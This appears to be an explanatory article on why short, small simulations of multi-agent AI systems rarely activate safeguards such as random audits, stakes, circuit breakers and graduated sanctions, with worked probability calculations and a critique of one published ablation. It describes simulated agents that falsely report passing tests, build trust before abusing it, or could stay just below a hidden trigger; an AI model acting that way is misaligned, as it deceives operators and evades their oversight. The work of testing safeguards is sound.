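# Why small simulations cannot test safeguards that only activate under rare conditions

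## What these safeguards are and what a simulation of them measures

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. It works in a loop, planning a step, taking it with its tools, observing the result and planning again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, and call a system multi-agent when two or more such agents can affect what the others do or know. Examples include a marketplace where purchasing agents haggle with selling agents and a shared database that agents write and review.

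A safeguard is a rule that limits harm by changing what agents may do or what it costs them. Some safeguards apply all the time, like a tax on every transaction. Others act only when a condition, called the trigger, is met. Each time the trigger is met and the safeguard acts is called an activation. Researchers often test safeguards in simulation before anyone relies on them, but those with triggers are difficult to test this way because the simulation may end before the trigger is met.

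### Four safeguards that wait for a trigger

Suppose agents write software for customers in a marketplace, and each finished job has a one in twenty chance that the operator reruns its tests. If the tests fail and the agent had reported that they passed, the agent pays a fine of several times its fee. This is a random audit. Its trigger requires that chance select the job and that the check find a violation, and its action is the fine. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, built the same rule into SWARM, a framework for simulating populations of agents under different rules, with separate settings for the audit probability and the penalty size.

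A stake is a deposit that an agent must hold to take part, and slashing is the loss of some or all of it after a violation. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent pay a bond into escrow before it accepts any high-consequence task. If an independent AI overseer verifies that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to an insurance pool or to the harmed party. The trigger is the verified misconduct, and the action is the forfeiture. But the agent must post the deposit up front, so a stake costs something even when no one misbehaves.

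Circuit breakers take their name and logic from stock exchange trading halts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives the simple case of an agent that automatically loses its permissions when its spending speeds up abnormally. A purchasing agent that normally spends $200 an hour and suddenly spends $5,000 in ten minutes would lose its payment access. The trigger is a measured quantity crossing a threshold, and the action is a halt. Tomašev and colleagues describe a tiered version that monitors the whole system for signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents. The mildest response raises costs or limits the request rate for particular agents, and the most severe pauses all non-essential activity.

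*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) sets out graduated sanctions for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Violations lead first to a warning, then to a limit on how often the agent may act, then to suspension of privileges, and eventually to a ban. Coordinated manipulation counts for more than a bad contribution. Each sanction has its own trigger, and an agent that goes through them in order must keep offending after each milder one to be banned. Bans should therefore be much rarer than warnings. Agents that seem merely broken go into a time-limited quarantine that does not count towards escalation, which makes the more severe sanctions rarer still.

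### Rounds, seeds and ablation

A simulation of these rules lets a population of agents interact in rounds, and the number of rounds is called the horizon. Aiersilan and Savitt's scenarios, for instance, have five to ten agents and last 20 epochs of 15 steps each, a horizon of 300 steps. The agents may be scripted, with fixed settings for how often and how badly they misbehave, or a language model may choose their actions.

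Much of what happens in a run depends on chance, including who meets whom, whose work turns out badly, and which job the audit selects. The program takes its random choices from a generator that produces a long, fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. The seed is a number that sets where the sequence begins, so running the same program with the same seed repeats the run exactly. Researchers use several seeds to see how far a result depends on luck.

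An ablation compares runs with one component switched on to runs with it switched off. Researchers often vary a setting instead, trying, say, five audit probabilities from zero to one half. If the comparison finds no detectable difference, the result is null.

Ablations usually work best in pairs. The same seed drives one run with the safeguard and one without it, and the difference between their outcomes, averaged over many seeds, estimates the safeguard's average effect. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026), a disease-modelling paper, gives the variance of this estimate as the variance of the outcome with the intervention, plus the variance without it, minus twice the covariance of the two, all divided by the number of pairs. Random variation that affects both runs equally cancels out, which makes the estimate more precise.

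Two runs that share a seed can still differ by chance, however. The generator supplies its numbers in order, and an audit lottery uses one number for every action. After the first lottery draw, events in the run with audits receive numbers that belonged to different events in the run without them. The two runs therefore drift apart even if no audit ever finds anything. Buffalo and colleagues illustrate this with a placebo vaccine that protects no one, but whose extra random draw for each recipient shifts every number after it. Averages over many seeds remain correct, but chance differences between paired runs no longer cancel properly, so a single pair shows very little. Their remedy is to tie each random number to the event that needs it ("agent 3 meets agent 7 in round 40") rather than to its place in the sequence.

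### What the average effect is made of

Sort the pairs by whether the safeguard activated at least once in the run that had it. The average effect then splits exactly into two parts:

*average effect = (probability of activation × effect given activation) + deterrent effect without activation*

The probability of activation is the share of runs in which the safeguard acted. The effect given activation is the average difference it made in those runs. The remaining term is the contribution of the other runs, in which the safeguard never acted but its presence may still have changed behaviour.

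A circuit breaker that trips in one run out of a hundred, and then prevents 50 units of harm, has an average effect of half a unit per run if it deters no one. An audit rule that activates in every second run and prevents one unit each time has the same average effect. An ablation that reports only the average gives both the same score, even though they would respond differently to a larger test. Adding agents or rounds would make the circuit breaker more likely to trip, perhaps much more likely, but we would learn nothing new about what it does when it trips. We need separate evidence for how often a safeguard activates and what it does when it activates.

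The formula classifies runs by whether the safeguard activated, not by why agents behaved as they did. If the threat of an audit restrains nine agents in a run where an audit fines the tenth, the formula counts the whole difference as "effect given activation". The deterrent term also includes any cost the safeguard imposes even when it doesn't activate, which matters for a stake.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models both how a stake deters theft and what it costs honest agents. The agent handles a volume of business in each period and chooses between honest work, which earns a fee, and a one-off theft. In an invented example, the volume is $1,000, the fee is 5 per cent and the agent could steal 40 per cent. Without a stake, theft brings $400 and honesty $50. If the agent must stake 36 per cent of the volume, theft still brings $400 but loses the agent its $360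 deposit, leaving $40. Honesty still brings $50, minus what the locked-up $360 could have earned elsewhere. At 2 per cent that is $7.20, leaving $42.80, so honesty now pays slightly better. The full model also counts the cost of doing good work, the cost of starting again under a new identity and the future income from a good reputation. The stake changes the agent's best choice without any slashing, but it also costs every honest agent $7.20. A simulation in which all agents are scripted to be honest would record that cost and no benefit.

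### Why a null result has several possible causes

Sometimes a null result has its obvious meaning, which is that the safeguard acted and the agents could react, but it did no good. At least four other situations produce the same result, and in all of them the safeguard may be worth having.

**The trigger was never met.** The population may have contained no serious offenders, the threshold may have been lenient, or the run may have been too short for a rare event. The probability of activation was then close to zero, and the experiment has no observations of the safeguard's effect once activated. A difference of exactly zero between paired runs with and without the safeguard usually indicates this, provided that the agents are scripted, the safeguard has no effect until it activates, and each random number is tied to a specific event.

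People who evaluate health and social programmes recognise a similar mistake. *We start where we are*, a study of how health services check the delivery of their own programmes, calls it a Type III error when a null result is blamed on the programme but staff had failed to carry it out as intended. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* requires evaluators to measure how faithfully a programme was delivered before judging what it contributed. A dormant safeguard differs in that it may be running exactly as its designers intended and merely lack an occasion to act, but counting activations before interpreting the outcome helps in both cases.

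**The safeguard activated, but the simulated agents could not respond to it.** A fine deters misconduct by making it less profitable, but an agent scripted to cheat in 30 per cent of its jobs will cheat at the same rate after being fined. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge this limit in their experiments, where largely rule-based agents treat taxes, freezes and audits as accounting entries. Agents built on language models can have a milder form of the problem. Johnson points out that many of them keep no memory between interactions, so an agent sanctioned in one round may have no record of the sanction in the next.

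Johnson distinguishes deterrence from containment. Deterrence works only if the agent or the person operating it notices the sanction and changes course. Containment doesn't depend on this, because a suspended agent cannot do damage whether or not it understands why it was suspended. So an inability to respond is a likely explanation when a fine has no effect, but a weaker one when a freeze or a ban has no effect.

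**Another safeguard dealt with the problem first.** Tomašev and colleagues recommend several layers of defence because no single measure will probably be enough, but one layer can hide another's effect in an ablation. If harm is 100 with no safeguards and 10 with audits alone, a circuit breaker alone, or both, a researcher who starts with both and removes only one will see no change. Each safeguard then looks useless, even though removing both would raise harm tenfold. Only runs that switch off different combinations of safeguards can reveal this.

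**The threat alone prevented violations.** The safeguard rarely activates because it works. Removing both the penalty and the threat would reveal this, since violations should rise. The null result appears when the ablation removes the penalty but leaves the threat in place. This can easily happen with language-model agents if the instructions in both sets of runs still mention audits, or with learning agents that formed their habits under the rule and have no time to unlearn them before the run ends. The null result also appears when someone judges a safeguard by how often it activates and doesn't measure violations.

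How far AI agents can be deterred is far from settled. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and legal liability, which restrain human employees, do not carry over to agents whose identities are transient. A financial stake is a stronger deterrent, because the money is lost even if the agent's identity is disposable. Publicity also helps deterrence, and Johnson wants agents and their operators to be able to look up the rules and their own standing. For circuit breakers on shared resources, however, Reid and colleagues want the exact trigger hidden so that agents cannot stay just below it.

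### What this changes for someone who runs the system

After a null result, an operator can keep, drop or recalibrate the safeguard. The right choice depends on which of these situations produced the result.

If the trigger was never met, the simulation measured only the burden of keeping the safeguard in place. Such a result is a poor reason to remove a circuit breaker that imposes almost no burden while idle. Lowering the threshold so that the breaker trips more often changes the safeguard being tested. A breaker that trips on ordinary fluctuations may do more harm than good, and its record would be weak evidence of how the original setting performs in an emergency. The operator needs a test in which the original trigger is met.

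If the simulated agents could not respond to penalties, recalibrating the penalties on the same simulation is futile. Doubling a fine does not change the behavior of an agent that ignores fines, and an operator might wrongly conclude that penalties do not work at any size. It is better to repeat the test with agents that can adapt, or to rely on sanctions that restrict what agents can do.

When one safeguard acts before another can, the second is a backup. Whether the backup is worth paying for depends on whether both would fail together. An audit and a circuit breaker that use the same faulty quality score offer much less protection than two independent safeguards would. If they use separate evidence, having both may justify the expense even if one never acts.

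Wrong decisions do the most direct damage when a safeguard works by deterrence. An operator who sees a year without any slashing may decide that the stake burdens honest agents for no benefit and remove it. In the example above, that would raise the payoff from theft from $40 back to $400.

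## The probability that a safeguard activates in a simulation of a given size

Suppose a run gives a safeguard's trigger n independent chances to be met, each with probability p. The expected number of activations is np, and the probability of no activations is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is very nearly e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on the expected number. If the expected number is 3, 5 per cent of runs have no activations. This rises to 37 per cent if the expected number is 1, and 90 per cent if it is 0.1.

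A random audit usually catches at least one violation, even in a small simulation. Suppose each agent does one job per round and breaks a rule in 2 per cent of rounds. The operator audits 5 per cent of jobs at random and catches every violation it checks. The probability p that a given job leads to a fine is then 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand. Ten agents do 5,000 jobs in 500 rounds, so a run produces five fines on average, and fewer than one run in a hundred produces none. A safeguard that activates only when the same agent offends repeatedly may activate much less often, even with the same number of agents and rounds.

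### A breaker that trips at five violations

A circuit breaker could replace the audit and freeze any agent that breaks the rule five times in a window of 50 rounds. An agent breaks the rule in 2 per cent of rounds on average, or once per window. If rounds are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability of exactly j violations as C(50, j) × 0.02^j × 0.98^(50−j), where C(50, j) is the number of ways to place j violations among 50 rounds. The probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four violations are 36.42, 37.16, 18.58, 6.07 and 1.45 per cent. These add up to 99.68 per cent, which leaves 0.32 per cent for five or more.

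A run of 500 rounds has ten separate windows, so ten agents provide 100 agent-windows. The expected number of freezes per run is 0.32, and 72.5 per cent of runs have no freeze. With five seeds, there is a 20 per cent chance (0.725^5) that no run has a freeze and the researcher never observes what one does.

| Agents | Expected freezes per run | Runs with no freeze | Chance of none in five seeds |
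|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 72.5% | 20% |
| 100 | 3.2 | 4% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 32 | practically none | practically zero |

Separate windows understate the figures, because three violations at the end of one window and two at the start of the next do not count as five. A breaker would more likely use a sliding window that covers the latest 50 rounds. Statisticians call the largest count in any such window the scan statistic, which *Approximation for the distribution of extremes of one dependent stationary sequences* (2012) defines for a series of rounds. A run of 500 rounds has 451 window positions, but multiplying 451 by the 0.32 per cent chance for one window would overcount badly, since one burst of violations fills many overlapping windows. A Poisson approximation that treats each burst as one event, like those in *Poisson approximation for two scan statistics with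 rates of convergence* (2014), avoids this. It gives about 10 per cent as the share of agents that trip the breaker within 500 rounds, against 3.2 per cent with separate windows. At that rate, roughly 35 per cent of ten-agent runs have no freeze, and 1,000 agents produce about 100 freezes. Separate windows are still good enough for comparing populations, and their arithmetic is easy to check.

The assumed violation rate affects the chance of a freeze much more than the type of window does. If agents break the rule in 1 per cent of rounds instead of 2, the chance of a freeze per window falls from 0.32 to 0.015 per cent, a factor of 22. If they break it in 4 per cent of rounds, the chance rises to 4.9 per cent, a factor of 15. A simulation whose agents break the rule somewhat less often than real ones can therefore underestimate the chance of activation by an order of magnitude, even if their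 average behaviour looks reasonable.

### What a run without activations rules out

The researcher doesn't normally know the 0.32 per cent figure, and may have only a set of runs in which nothing happened. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate from such runs. The limit is the rate p at which n independent trials would have a 5 per cent chance of producing no event, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one event would have been more than 95 per cent.

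Five runs of ten agents contain 500 agent-windows. If no freezes occur, the 95 per cent upper bound on the freeze rate is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent per agent-window, which is nearly twice the true rate. The five runs therefore cannot rule out a rate that would produce 60 freezes per run in a deployment of 1,000 agents.

The bound holds only if the 500 windows are independent. If something common to a whole run, such as an instruction that all the agents receive, determines whether any of them misbehave, the researcher has five trials rather than 500. The 3/n approximation is too crude for so few trials, but solving (1 − p)^5 = 0.05 shows that up to 45 per cent of runs could contain a freeze.

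The rule gives an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. Drug regulators use it for side effects that no trial participant experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can produce paradoxical results, because the limit can put an unobserved side effect in a higher frequency category than its real rate warrants. Similarly, if a safeguard never activates in a short test, its activation rate could be 0.6 per cent or practically zero.

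*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses the rule in reverse to choose the number of runs. To claim that an agent damages the network less than 1 per cent of the time, the benchmark needs a few hundred runs per condition with no damage. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number for a 1 per cent rate as 299. At the breaker's rate of 0.32 per cent, it takes 932 agent-windows, or about ten runs of ten agents, to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one freeze.

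Kaur also calculates how much evidence a record without events provides about the event's rate. The absence of an event is good evidence only when the event was likely to occur. Suppose a harmful output occurs either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, and 520 prompts produce none. That result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it barely distinguishes them. If the possible rates are instead 1 per cent and half a per cent, the same result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate.

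Even large simulations can miss rarer events. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained agents at DeepMind to keep a simulated humanoid standing. A typical fully trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall required more than 300,000 episodes, more than the training had used. When the team tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions by random testing, 36 never failed, so the test could not rank them. A simulation likewise cannot rank several circuit breakers that never tripped. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, explain that when an event's probability is far below 1/n, its observed frequency in n random samples is almost always zero, whether the probability is one in ten billion or one in a hundred billion billion. They therefore use methods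 that extrapolate from small samples or search for the rare inputs.

Measuring how often a safeguard activates is also much harder than seeing it activate once. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) gives the relative error of plain Monte Carlo, which runs the unaltered simulation many times and counts events, as about 1/√(Np) for N trials. Np is the expected number of events, so a 10 per cent error requires about 100 freezes. Producing that many takes about 310 runs with ten agents and about three with 1,000. Importance sampling and splitting can estimate the same 0.32 per cent with much less computation.

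### How rarity dilutes the average effect

A few activations may be too few for an ablation to detect the breaker's effect. If the breaker activates in a fraction q of runs, changes the outcome by Δ in those runs and deters no one, its average effect is qΔ. This average shrinks as q falls, but the ordinary variation between runs, with standard deviation σ, does not. A comparison of two unpaired sets of runs needs about 16σ²/(qΔ)² runs in each set to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 per cent significance level, so the number of runs needed grows as 1/q².

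If the breaker activates in every run and its effect is as large as the ordinary variation (Δ = σ), 16 runs with it and 16 without are enough to detect the effect. With ten agents, it activates in 27 per cent of runs, and about 210 runs are needed in each set. Raising the threshold from five violations to six reduces activations to 4.7 per cent of runs and increases the requirement to about 7,300 runs in each set. Five seeds have almost no chance of detecting the effect in either case, even though each activation has as large an effect as before.

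Companies that test changes to their websites constantly face this problem, because few of the visitors they assign to a new feature ever see it. Wayfair's *When Assigned Isn't Exposed* describes a test of AI-written review summaries at the online furniture retailer. Across all customers, about 4.2 million per group, the summaries changed the rate of adding items to the cart by −0.01 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Only 34 per cent of customers scrolled far enough to see a summary. Among them, about 1.4 million per group, the rate rose by a statistically significant 0.20 per cent.

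Wayfair's figures don't quite fit its view that this is a clear case of dilution. An effect of 0.20 per cent in 34 per cent of customers should give an average of +0.07 per cent, not −0.01, so customers who never saw a summary must have moved by about −0.12 per cent. That may be noise, or the feature may have affected people who didn't scroll down, for instance by slowing the page, in which case the triggered comparison is misleading. Wayfair runs a standard check for this but does not report its result for this test.

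The remedy carries over to simulations. Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Zero to Hero*, describe the usual method: estimate the effect among cases that met the trigger, then multiply by the share of cases that did. This cuts the variance of the average effect by a factor of about 1/q, or 20 when 5 per cent of cases meet the trigger. The number of runs then grows as 1/q and no longer as 1/q². In the breaker example, about 58 runs in each set replace 210, and about 340 replace 7,300. (Wayfair's claim that a 10 per cent trigger rate makes the effect detectable with 100 times fewer observations counts only triggered customers. Ten customers have to visit for each one of those, so the saving in visitors is tenfold.)

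On a live website, it is hard to know which customers in the comparison group *would* have met the trigger. Simulations largely avoid this problem because the researcher can leave the violation counter running in the runs without the safeguard, disconnect only the freeze, and record when the freeze would have happened. Paired runs with event-specific random numbers achieve much the same thing, since pairs without an activation add no noise. *ANI-Gamut* does something similar by replaying the same network faults under each condition and comparing the cases where a fault caused damage under only one condition.

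This shortcut leaves out any deterrent effect, so to test a stake or a well-publicised audit, the researcher has to compare all the runs, which requires the larger sample.

### More seeds cannot replace a longer horizon

When a safeguard counts violations over a 50-round window, extending a run by ten windows raises the chance of activation about as much as adding a new seed, because old violations soon drop out of the count. Other safeguards count every violation in the run. Suppose the operator bans an agent at its fifth violation, however long ago the other four occurred. An agent that offends in 2 per cent of rounds has a 97 per cent chance of being banned in a single run of 500 rounds. Ten runs of 50 rounds take the same compute, but the chance of a ban in at least one of them is only 3.2 per cent. Runs of four rounds would never produce a ban, however many seeds were used, because they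 are too short for five violations.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem, in which an agent must pass k milestones to complete a dangerous task. Each attempt at a milestone succeeds with a small probability p, and the agent has B attempts in total. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it completes the task with a probability of about Bp^k. If it keeps its progress, the probability is about (Bp)^k/k!, provided Bp is small. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the first probability but multiplies the second by 16. Doubling the number of separate runs only doubles the chance of seeing a completion in either case.

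The same test results can thus support very different claims about a deployment. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that has failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If failures erase the agent's progress, these results support the claim, at 97.5 per cent confidence, that it has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same claim holds only up to 10 attempts.

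Permanent strikes correspond to progress that the agent keeps. Strikes that expire fall between the two cases, since one honest round does not erase a record. The run length a simulation needs depends on the longest memory in the rule. Once a run covers that period many times over, extra seeds are a fair substitute for extra rounds. In shorter runs, extra seeds mostly repeat the early part of a process whose trigger comes later. The run must also be long enough for agents to change. An agent that needs 2,000 rounds to discover that audits are rare will look deterred in a simulation of 300 rounds.

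### What happens to a trigger as the population grows

A larger population provides more agent-windows, but it also changes the quantities that triggers depend on. Suppose the marketplace stops all trading as soon as any agent reaches five violations in a window. This happens in 27 per cent of runs with ten agents and 96 per cent of runs with 100. With 1,000 agents it happens in 96 per cent of *windows*, so the marketplace would hardly ever be open. The rule depends on the worst agent, and the worst of 1,000 is usually much worse than the worst of ten, even when all of them have the same tendencies. For the 1,000-agent simulation to behave something like the ten-agent one, the designer would have to raise the threshold to seven violations, which stops trading in 45 per cent of runs, or to eight, which stops it in 6 per cent.

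Real populations are not uniform, which widens the gap. If one agent in 500 breaks the rule in 10 per cent of rounds, it will trip the five-violation breaker, which is meant for such agents, in 57 per cent of its windows. A population of 1,000 has two such agents on average. A simulation that draws ten agents from the same source has a 2 per cent chance of including one.

Triggers on a population average, by contrast, are less likely to activate by chance as the number of agents grows. Suppose trading stops when violations across the whole marketplace reach 4 per cent of agent-rounds in a window, twice the normal level. Ten agents produce 500 agent-rounds per window and an average of ten violations, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Chance alone produces 20 or more violations in about 0.31 per cent of windows, almost the same probability as five violations by one agent. The fluctuations of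 an average shrink as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. With 1,000 independent agents, the 4 per cent threshold is 32 standard deviations above normal, so chance alone will practically never reach it. In a ten-agent simulation, the safeguard therefore activates in about 3 per cent of runs because of random variation that is negligible in the large system.

That calculation depends heavily on the agents being independent. If the behaviour of any two agents has correlation ρ, the variance of an average over k agents is (σ²/k)[1 + (k − 1)ρ], a formula that *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) applies to agents built on the same model. As k grows, the variance approaches ρσ² instead of zero. With a correlation of only 0.05, the average over 1,000 agents fluctuates about as much as the average over 20 independent ones, and the 4 per cent threshold is 4.5 standard deviations away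 instead of 32. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar limit on the information that copies of one model can supply, however many an operator adds.

Errors by different language models can be strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they share a developer or a base architecture. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent hands its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the missions where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association, but choosing one from a different vendor made no further detectable difference. These agents worked on the same mission, one after the other, so failures would probably be less correlated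 among agents with unrelated jobs. Even so, it would be rash to assume that the errors of a thousand copies of one model average out as independent errors would.

Suppose that in 1 per cent of windows a common cause, such as a faulty software update, raises every agent's violation rate from 2 to 10 per cent. The average then passes 4 per cent whether there are ten agents or 1,000, so the large marketplace stops trading in 1 per cent of windows. The ten-agent simulation stops in about 1.3 per cent of windows, and just under a quarter of those stops happen by chance, without a faulty update. If a researcher averages over all the stops, the estimated effect of stopping mixes responses to a real fault with interruptions of a healthy market.

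Correlation also affects individual freezes, though it does not change their expected number, np. If 1,000 agents always did exactly the same thing, the five-violation breaker would still average 32 freezes per run, but 97 per cent of runs would have none, and in the rest all 1,000 agents would freeze together. The formula (1 − p)^n for the probability of no freezes, and the rule of three derived from it, require agents to be independent.

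Agents can also become correlated just by interacting. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words and score if they match. To simulate large populations with less computation, they extracted each language model's choice probabilities and used those to simulate the agents. In small groups, chance early in the game often decided which word everyone adopted. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o populations that settled on the favoured word rose from 63 per cent in the smallest groups to 100 per cent in the largest. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

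A safeguard that activates when a population adopts the less favoured word would therefore act in over a third of the smallest simulations and in none of the largest. A safeguard triggered by the favoured word would act in every large population. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the pull of the majority stayed stable or grew slightly with size, so large groups were probably at least as easy to tip into a harmful consensus as groups of 50.

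An operator who sets thresholds by watching ten agents can therefore set them too low or too high for 1,000. A rule that stops trading after five violations by any agent would stop 1,000 agents almost continuously, even though it seems sensible with ten. A threshold of 3 per cent for the marketplace average would seem too sensitive, because ten agents reach it by chance in 57 per cent of runs, so the operator might raise it to 4 per cent. The breaker would then not trip if the average rose from 2 to 3 per cent, which with 1,000 independent agents is 16 standard deviations above normal and almost certainly means that something has gone wrong.

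## Simulated AI societies in which the safeguard never activated

Johnson's test of graduated sanctions is the clearest published case of a safeguard that never activated. The sanctions, which escalate from warnings to bans, apply to agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Johnson simulated them together with several other rules and reports that no agent ever received a sanction.

### A hundred agents, 500 rounds and no sanctions

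In the simulation, agents propose pieces of knowledge, called chunks, and vote on which to accept. Two new chunks arrive in each round, and five agents review each one. A run lasts 500 rounds and produces 1,000 chunks. Half are good, 30 per cent mediocre and 20 per cent bad, according to a quality score assigned by the program.

Each of the 100 agents follows one of seven types of script. Honest agents vote according to a chunk's quality, lazy ones approve everything, and sycophants agree with the voter who has the highest reputation. Malicious agents manipulate votes, strategic ones exploit the rules selectively, and adaptive ones build trust before abusing it. Broken agents malfunction occasionally. The moderate scenario has 40 honest, 10 malicious and 5 adaptive agents, while the high-adversity scenario has 25 honest, 20 malicious and 10 adaptive.

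An agent receives a sanction if it commits enough violations within 50 rounds. Johnson ran both scenarios with 30 seeds each, then switched off one component at a time and ran them again. The main outcome is precision, the share of accepted chunks that are good.

| Component switched off | Precision, moderate | Precision, high adversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Hidden voting | 0.744 | 0.721 |
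| Reputation weighting | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Cap on farming reputation | 0.838 | 0.815 |
| Graduated sanctions | 0.826 | 0.807 |

Removing the sanctions left precision unchanged to the third decimal, whereas removing any other component changed it. The other three measures (the share of good chunks accepted, the inequality of reputations and the rate of mistaken sanctions) and all the standard deviations also match to the third decimal. Johnson explains that no agent committed enough violations within any 50-round window to reach even the first level of sanctions. Disputes were also too infrequent for any agent to reach the limit on how many it could file.

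Thirty runs without a sanction are still consistent, by the rule of three, with sanctions in up to about 10 per cent of runs. Each run lasted 500 rounds, so a knowledge base that operated for 50,000 rounds could have sanctions in about ten of its hundred 500-round periods.

### Why identical rows point to an idle component

A run with sanctions and a run without them stay identical under the same seed until a sanction changes something. One sanction could be enough to make them diverge. It lowers the sanctioned agent's reputation, which reduces the weight of its votes and can tip a close decision. That decision alters the reputations of other agents, and the two runs diverge further.

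If the runs had diverged, their averages would be very unlikely to match. Precision varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.015 in the moderate scenario, so two independent sets of 30 runs would agree to the third decimal about one time in ten. If all eight averages, four in each of two scenarios, were independent, they would all agree by chance about once in ten million attempts.

Rounding to three decimals could still hide a few sanctions near the end of a run, when their effects have no time to spread. A run accepts roughly 600 chunks, so one extra bad chunk in one run lowers the 30-run average by only 0.00005. Researchers can rule out hidden sanctions by comparing the complete logs of paired runs.

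In *The Contagion Tensor*, Liu (2026) simulated groups of three or five agents that exchange text or images, and measured how far their outputs drift compared with those of an isolated agent. One module of the simulator disturbs the outputs, but only when the agents exchange images. Switching it off lowered the average drift ratio for images from 1.40 to 0.87 and left the text runs identical byte for byte. Liu gave each agent a separate seed at each step, so removing the module couldn't change the random numbers used elsewhere.

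Liu explains that the module had no effect on text because the program never calls it there, so we can't infer from the zero difference what the module would do to text if it ran. Liu recommends switching off modules one by one as a standard check on simulators. In this case, the check revealed that the apparent effect of images came entirely from the module.

Differing outputs do not prove that a safeguard activated, since an audit lottery can make two runs diverge without finding anything. Identical outputs can also have causes other than an unmet trigger. The switch that turns the safeguard off may not be connected to anything, or the program may record a sanction without restricting the agent. Researchers have to count activations directly to tell these cases apart.

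### An inconsistency in the reported sanctions

Such a count would be especially useful for Johnson's results, because one column contradicts the statement that nobody reached the first level. Johnson defines the false positive rate as the share of honest and broken agents that receive a sanction of the second level or above, and reports a rate of 3.3 per cent in the moderate scenario and 6.8 per cent under high adversity. Each moderate run has 50 honest or broken agents and each high-adversity run has 35, so these rates imply about 50 wrongly sanctioned agents over the 30 moderate runs and about 71 over the high-adversity runs.

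The rates stay the same when sanctions are off. They are also 4.2 and 5.1 per cent in a comparison system that accepts every contribution automatically. The column therefore probably doesn't count sanctions that took effect. It may instead count agents whose behaviour the program classifies as deserving a sanction, whether or not they receive one.

A more worrying possibility is that agents reached the second level but the simulated sanctions had no effect. Longer runs would then also produce identical rows, and the code would need fixing. Johnson attributes the higher rate under high adversity to the difficulty of classifying behaviour and considers both rates acceptable. But if no agent was sanctioned, the simulation provides no evidence of how accurately the protocol sanctions agents.

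### Why the agents may never have met the trigger

If Johnson's statement is right and the column is wrong, we still need to explain why none of the 100 agents, most of which were not honest, received a warning. Johnson suggests that reputation weighting may have dealt with the bad behaviour first, or that the thresholds were too lenient for runs of this length. Both may have contributed.

The set-up gives some support to the idea that the thresholds were too lenient. Each round has ten votes and two submissions, shared among 100 agents. An average agent therefore casts about five votes and submits one chunk in a 50-round window, so even one that broke a rule every time it acted would commit only about six violations in that time. Longer runs would help only in proportion to their length, because old violations expire. Johnson proposes lower thresholds, which would make sanctions more likely,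 and tighter windows, which on their own would make them less likely.

Reputation weighting is less convincing as an explanation on its own. It reduces the harm a malicious vote does, but the vote still counts as a violation, and the trigger depends on the number of violations, not the harm. Weighting can only prevent sanctions if agents with poor reputations get fewer chances to misbehave, which is possible because the simulation chooses reviewers by a weighted lottery. Turning off reputation weighting and counting the sanctions would test this. If weighting had been making sanctions unnecessary, some should now appear, and removing both weighting and sanctions should do more damage than removing weighting alone. Johnson's ablations don't include that second comparison because they remove only one component at a time.

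The sanctions may also punish different misconduct from what the simulated agents commit. The violations that count most are coordinated manipulation and abuse of the system, but Johnson's malicious agents mainly manipulate votes, and none of the seven types is designed to collude or flood the system with disputes. Johnson acknowledges that the protocol cannot detect an agent that biases outcomes without breaking a rule, and suggests adding agents that harass others through repeated disputes. If this mismatch is the main reason the safeguard never activated, running more rounds or seeds will not produce many sanctions.

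### How large current simulations are

Johnson could run 500 rounds with 30 seeds because scripted agents need almost no compute. With one language model call per decision, a run would need about 6,000 calls. Comparing results with and without sanctions, in two scenarios with 30 seeds each, would take 720,000 calls. Simulations with language model agents are usually much smaller or have far fewer runs.

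*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated 18 agents bartering three goods for 200 rounds. It added as many as 16 scripted "trolls" that always take goods without delivering their own, and compared eight sets of rules with one run each.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses the GovSim fishery, where five agents share a stock of fish for up to 12 rounds. The agents can write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Each condition was run 40 times, with five seeds for each of eight language models.

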